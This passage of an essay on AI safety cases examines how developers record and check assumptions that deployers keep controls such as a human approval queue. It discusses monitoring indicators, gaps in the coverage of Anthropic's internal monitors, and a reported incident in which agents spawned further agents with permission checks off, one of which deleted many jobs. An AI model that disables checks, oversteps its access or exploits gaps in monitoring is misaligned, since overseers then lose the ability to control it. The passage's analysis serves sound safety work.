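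Those contractors were not customers, and the assessment covered models that misbehave by themselves, not people who misuse them. Still, the incident shows that a list of approved customers may not include everyone who can reach a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does consider external use, and rates catastrophic harm from it as unlikely compared with internal use, and only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

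A safety case should credit monitoring only for the breaches it can detect. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Anthropic's scheme for keeping monitoring data in customers' own clouds entered public testing in November. The scheme would be a good reason to assume fewer undetected cyberattacks, but not to assume that more customers have an approval queue.

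Giving deployers' compliance **full credit** would mean trusting deployers as society trusts many professionals. Hospitals rely on pharmacists to check doses, and airlines rely on pilots to complete their checklists, often with nobody else verifying each step. On this view, a developer may rely on a hospital's promise about how it will use an AI agent, just as patients rely on the hospital's staff.

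The framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues allows a safety case to rely on deployers' compliance. One of its example claims about the deployment setting is that "companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service". (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.) Under the framework, the developer should justify such a claim before relying on it.

The best argument for full credit is that every safety case relies on somebody's compliance. A filter on the developer's servers works only while the developer's staff leave it on, and Anthropic's staff ran the human feedback platforms for eleven months without noticing that the filters were off. If nobody's compliance counted, no safety case could succeed. A supporter of the no-credit approach could reply that a developer can inspect its own systems much more easily than those of 50,000 other companies.

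Trust in pharmacists and pilots also depends on training, licences and the investigation of serious mistakes. Even doctors skipped most of the liver tests for patients taking troglitazone. A dentist's licence covers dentistry, and the body that issued it probably has no rule about approval queues. A bank whose regulator inspects its AI systems would have a much stronger claim to full credit for compliance.

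A developer can take different approaches to different harms. For threatening emails, it could set *b* at the upper limit from random audits and accept that a few incidents will happen. For an agent that could help start an epidemic, it should set *b* at 100% and rely on limits that no deployer can switch off.

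## How should assumptions about deployers be recorded and checked?

If a developer sets *b* at the limit its audits support, its safety case depends on a claim about thousands of other organisations. That claim can become false at any time, even if the developer changes nothing, so somebody has to write it down and keep checking it.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose a framework with six steps: describe the system and its planned release, list the unacceptable outcomes, justify the deployment assumptions, divide the system into smaller parts, assess the risk from each part alone, and assess the risk from the parts together. The third step includes the claim that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service.

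The paper has a single paragraph on how a developer would justify an assumption like this, and its example is a different claim, that outsiders won't steal the model's weights without serious help from AI. Third-party auditors could test that claim by attacking the developer's security, because the developer owns the servers and can invite the attack. The developer has no such access to the offices of 50,000 deployers, and the paragraph doesn't mention the terms of service.

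### Assumptions that need evidence

Clymer and colleagues draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of flow chart that safety engineers developed in the 1990s. It has six basic symbols.

| Symbol | What it contains | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim that needs support | At most 2% of deployments send mail that nobody approved |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the argument breaks a goal into smaller ones | Estimate incidents from the number of deployments in breach |
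| Solution (circle) | Evidence | The results of 300 audits |
| Context (rounded box) | The setting | Companies that use the model through the developer's API |
| Assumption (oval marked "A") | A statement the author leaves unsupported | Mail servers deliver a message only to the address on it |
| Justification (oval marked "J") | The reason for a choice | Auditors visit older deployments because compliance can fade |

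In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a developer could record "deployers keep the approval rule" as a claim, drawn as a rectangle, or as an assumption, drawn as an oval. A claim needs evidence beneath it or a small diamond marking it as unfinished, whereas an assumption is deliberately left unsupported. If the developer records the rule as an assumption, the diagram can look complete even though its most doubtful statement has no evidence.

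Most deployment assumptions should be recorded in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as goals, which are drawn as rectangles and need support, rather than as assumptions, which are drawn as ovals and accepted without it. Compliance with the approval rule should be a goal because it is in serious doubt, the developer can collect evidence about it, and the argument fails without it. Clymer and colleagues likewise treat the security of the weights as a goal, labelled "G07". Ovals still have legitimate uses, since no safety case can prove everything.

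A claim can also need an expiry condition. In the example safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for some further training. Once progress exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The email agent needs a similar limit on the number of deployments. With the invented figures used earlier, growth from 50,000 to 200,000 deployers would raise the expected number of incidents from 5 to 20 a year, even if the compliance rate stayed the same.

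### How carmakers' suppliers state their assumptions

The car industry has a procedure for suppliers that don't know how their customers will use a part. For example, a chip maker may design a processor for braking systems before it knows which car the processor will go into. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

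The chip maker lists its assumptions about the rest of the car, known as assumptions of use, usually in a safety manual. A typical assumption is that a separate "watchdog" circuit will detect when the processor stops responding and put the system into a safe state. The company that builds the braking system must confirm that each assumption is true of its own design. If it has left out the watchdog, it must change the design or show that the system is safe without one.

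The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position to the chip maker. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that recent safety cases for the most advanced models consider capabilities separately from any specific deployment. It proposes connecting an argument about the model to another about the whole system around it, including human oversight. The developer would then state that it assumes an approval queue, and the software firm that builds the email agent would show that the queue exists.

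The main difference is who confirms the assumption. A firm that makes brakes employs safety engineers and has to produce its own safety case, while a firm that sells email agents to dentists may do neither. The second firm could confirm the assumption by ticking a box, which would reveal as little as the surveys in the fentanyl program did.

A test would be better evidence than a ticked box that a firm's approval queue works. Before granting full access, the developer could ask the firm to have its agent write a message to an address the developer controls, and to leave the message unapproved for an hour. If the message arrives during that hour, the queue doesn't work. A firm could still remove the queue the day after passing the test, but the test would catch firms that had misunderstood the rule or built the queue badly.

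Anthropic's hacking tests show what can happen when nobody confirms an assumption of use. In that case, the assumption was that the test network was closed. Anthropic has since written best practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

### A full entry for the email agent

A developer could keep a register with one entry for each of its deployment assumptions. The entry below uses the same invented figures as before.

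| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 98% of email-agent deployments hold every outgoing message until a person approves it |
| Scope | Up to 50,000 deployments that use the developer's API |
| What depends on it | The estimate that agents without a working queue cause at most 5 incidents a year |
| Who enforces it | The deployer, with a queue in its own code; the developer can suspend access |
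| Evidence | 300 random audits found no breach; in a trial, the auditors caught half of the faulty queues that the developer had planted |
| Indicator | Each month, the developer emails a question to 500 randomly chosen agents at night and counts the replies that arrive within a minute |
| Threshold | More than 5 fast replies in a month, or one breach in an audit |
| Owner | The head of deployment safety, by name |
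| Next review | March 1, 2027, or sooner if the developer releases a new model, adds a reseller or changes its terms |
| If the claim fails | Accept no new email agents; require the developer's own mail tool within 30 days; suspend deployers that refuse |

The claim contains a number because "deployers keep the approval rule" would be false as soon as one deployer broke it, and nobody would know whether that mattered. A claim of 98% allows for some breaches, and an auditor can still disprove it.

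The scope excludes isolated networks and downloadable weights, where the developer could neither collect the evidence nor carry out the response. For those channels, the safety case should set *b* at 100%.

The evidence only just supports 98%. If an audit catches half of all breaches, 300 clean audits put the upper limit on the breach rate at 2%. A single breach found in the sample would raise that limit to about 3.2%, so one is enough to cross the threshold.

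The test emails are possible because anyone can write to an email agent. If an agent answers a question about parking within ten seconds at 3 a.m., a person is very unlikely to have approved the reply. A fixed message saying the office is closed doesn't count. If 0.5% of agents reply that fast for an innocent reason, such as a night shift, the developer gets a false alarm about once every two years. If 2% reply that fast, the developer has about a 93% chance of noticing in any given month. The test can catch careless deployers, but a dishonest one can evade it by adding a delay.

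The owner shouldn't work in sales, because suspending customers costs the company money. The owner also shouldn't be able to change the threshold alone. In 2026, Anthropic changed one of its thresholds from AI that could "significantly help" people make new biological or chemical weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it may be right. Still, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the bar for adjusting one should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

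A review date forces somebody to renew the claim. Clymer and colleagues similarly limit a safety case to a "deployment window", after which regulators would have to reassess the system, as they do when nuclear licences are renewed. Each review of the email agent should include deployments several months old, because compliance may decline as it did with troglitazone's liver tests.

The developer has to decide in advance how it will respond if the claim fails, because that is when the pressure to keep serving customers will be greatest. Clymer and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which a developer withdraws all its AI systems after one clear attempt to cause a catastrophe, until reviewers approve the safety case again. That would be excessive for a missing queue at a dental practice. A more proportionate response is to replace the default with a barrier by moving email agents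 to the developer's own mail tool.

#### The entry that matters more

This entry covers only whether a queue exists. A separate entry must cover whether the person who approves the messages reads them.

On the same figures, the 49,000 agents with a working queue would attempt about 245 threatening emails a year. The estimate of 5 incidents assumes that reviewers stop all of them. If reviewers stopped only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, about 212 threats would get through. Receptionists should stop more than that. If they stopped 90%, about 25 threats would still get through, five times as many as from all the deployments that broke the rule.

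A developer that worked only on compliance could therefore eliminate breaches and still leave most of the danger in place. It could test reviewers by asking deployers to put an occasional harmless but obviously wrong draft in the queue and record whether anyone stops it. A reviewer who expects such drafts may also read more carefully.

### Checking between audits

A deployer can remove its queue the day after an audit. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, uses "safety performance indicators" to catch changes of this kind. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached by engineers to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, they have reason to reject the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

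The monthly test emails are an indicator in this sense because they can show that the queues are missing, which the number of deployers that have accepted the terms cannot do.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes combining such indicators with safety arguments that software can partly check. When the system or the evidence changes, the software helps people find the claims that need revision. The paper's worked example concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can retest that ability at any time, but for the email agent it needs information from other companies that better software doesn't provide.

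Clymer and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring, which independent auditors could do. They would have regulators revoke a system's certification immediately if new evidence invalidates its safety case. One of their reasons is that users' behavior can change a great deal after release.

#### Indicators that stop working

A developer may see no warnings because the indicator has failed. Anthropic found this when one setting disabled both its biological weapons filters and their logs.

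An indicator can also miss the activity where problems occur. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that Anthropic's monitors of internal traffic check all of the reasoning from common types of agent, but only 0.2% of some other traffic that involves tools. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in this rarely checked traffic. A monitor that checked one transcript in 500 at random would have about a 1% chance of checking any of six bad runs.

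In another case from the same report, Anthropic was not monitoring the agents involved. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

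The best protection is to test the indicator itself. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. For the email agent, the developer could run a few dummy dental practices with no approval queue and check whether the monthly test flags them.

#### Deployments the developer can't see

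All of these examples come from inside Anthropic, where the company can read its own logs. It has much less information about its customers, and some of them have good reasons not to share more. For example, a dentist's mail contains medical details, and a developer that stored all of it to check for approval queues would create a new privacy risk.

Some checks need very little data. If the deployer's code reports a message as sent within a fifth of a second of the model's request, nobody could have approved it. A developer could measure this delay as traffic passes through and keep only a count of such messages for each customer, without storing any text. This would also catch agents that the developer can't reach with a test email because they write only to a company's own staff. A reseller could run the same count and pass on the totals.

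The developer can't choose deployments at random without a list of them, and the software firms that sell the agents may be the only ones who know how many dental practices use them. The developer's contract could require these firms to report how many email agents they run and to provide an address for testing each one. A firm could leave some out, so this moves part of the problem from the dental practices to the software firms, but there are far fewer firms than practices to audit.

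### What Anthropic's risk reports assume

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. These reports rely on claims about what other organisations will do. They consider outside deployers mainly as places where a model might commit sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or steering a government's decisions, so they don't discuss routine controls such as a dental practice's approval queue.

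Those claims go back to the first report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic (2025) sent to METR for outside review. It covered nine ways sabotage could happen, which METR (2025) lists. Two involved sabotage outside Anthropic, of research at other large AI developers and of decisions in major governments. Both appear again in Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, where Anthropic admits that it knows less about how others use the model than about its own use.

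The company's broader risk report from the same month rates each factor that reduces the danger. The table's last column is not from the report.

| What Anthropic assumes | Its rating as a safeguard | What could show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The terms of service keep rival developers from large, long-running use of Claude to build competing models | Weak | Traffic, where privacy rules let Anthropic look |
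| Staff at rival developers would probably notice a model taking steps towards a catastrophe | Moderate | A report from the rival |
| Staff in governments would probably notice | Weak | A report from the government |
| Governments use the models cautiously | Moderate | News that one relies on them heavily |

Anthropic was right to give its terms of service the lowest rating. It concedes that privacy limits enforcement, but still thinks the ban probably prevents rivals from using Claude at large scale and over long periods to develop competing models. That same month, it accused three rivals of copying Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts. The report considers a different danger, that a rival would use Claude as part of its research team, but copying Claude's answers is also large-scale use of Claude to build a competing model, and the terms did not prevent it.

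The difference between the two ratings for staff is harder to understand. Anthropic describes its ability to monitor rivals and governments in almost the same words, and says that staff at both would have a fairly good chance of noticing trouble. Perhaps it thinks an AI company's staff are more likely to recognise strange behavior, but it doesn't explain the difference.

#### Thresholds for models, rumours for deployers

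The February report also contains something close to a register, a list of 13 claims on which its conclusions depend, each with circumstances that would cast doubt on it. Several of these circumstances are precise. For example, Anthropic would reconsider its claim about monitoring if it used a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. A score above 60% on a test of secret sabotage would also be "reason for concern".

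Only one of the 13 claims is about how outsiders use Claude. The claim is that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence important decisions. Anthropic would reconsider this if it gained "credible evidence" that a government where Claude is deployed was using any language model in that way. The list doesn't include an indicator or name anyone to look for the evidence. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, so evidence of heavy reliance would probably have to come from the government itself or from a journalist.

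The list omits the claim that rivals obey the terms of service, which may be reasonable, since Anthropic gives that claim little weight. It also omits the claim that deployers' own staff would notice trouble. This omission is more serious, because Anthropic rates that as a moderate safeguard at rival developers.

In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A safety case needs published ratings to be updated in response to new evidence, as this one was, but the evidence came from testing and not from monitoring deployers. Anthropic also argues in the August report that outside organisations probably use the models less, and more conservatively, than it does. The matplotlib agent's deployer did not act conservatively, although what a single hobbyist's agent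 did is far from the kind of catastrophe the report considers.

#### Who checks the reports

Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. They cite Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both, with outside experts writing a risk case against the developer's safety case. For the email agent, those experts could buy agents from several software firms and see how many send mail without asking.

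METR's reviews come closest to this in practice. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage by Opus 4.6 but found that another part of the February report, on the danger that AI could automate research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which sets out this criticism, also drew on unpublished material from Anthropic. An outside reviewer with access to private evidence can therefore reach a different view from the developer and publish it.

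In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, the authority to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

### Other developers

Other companies publish safety frameworks, which Buhl and colleagues describe as general plans for managing risk rather than arguments about a particular system. A company can promise in its framework to monitor customers without stating how many of them it expects to follow a particular rule.

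OpenAI comes closest to stating such a claim in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. One safeguard it describes, "trust-based access", depends on the claim that people given access to a model won't use it to cause severe harm. That claim concerns deliberate misuse by customers and doesn't cover a well-meaning company that forgets to set up an approval queue.

METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, has headings for monitoring after release, independent assessors, report updates and assigning responsibility. A developer could fit most of the email agent's register entry under these headings. Companies that sign the code are asked to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and to update their reports if those conditions arise. "More than 2% of deployers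 have no approval queue" could be one of those conditions. But the companies send these reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether any company has included such a condition.
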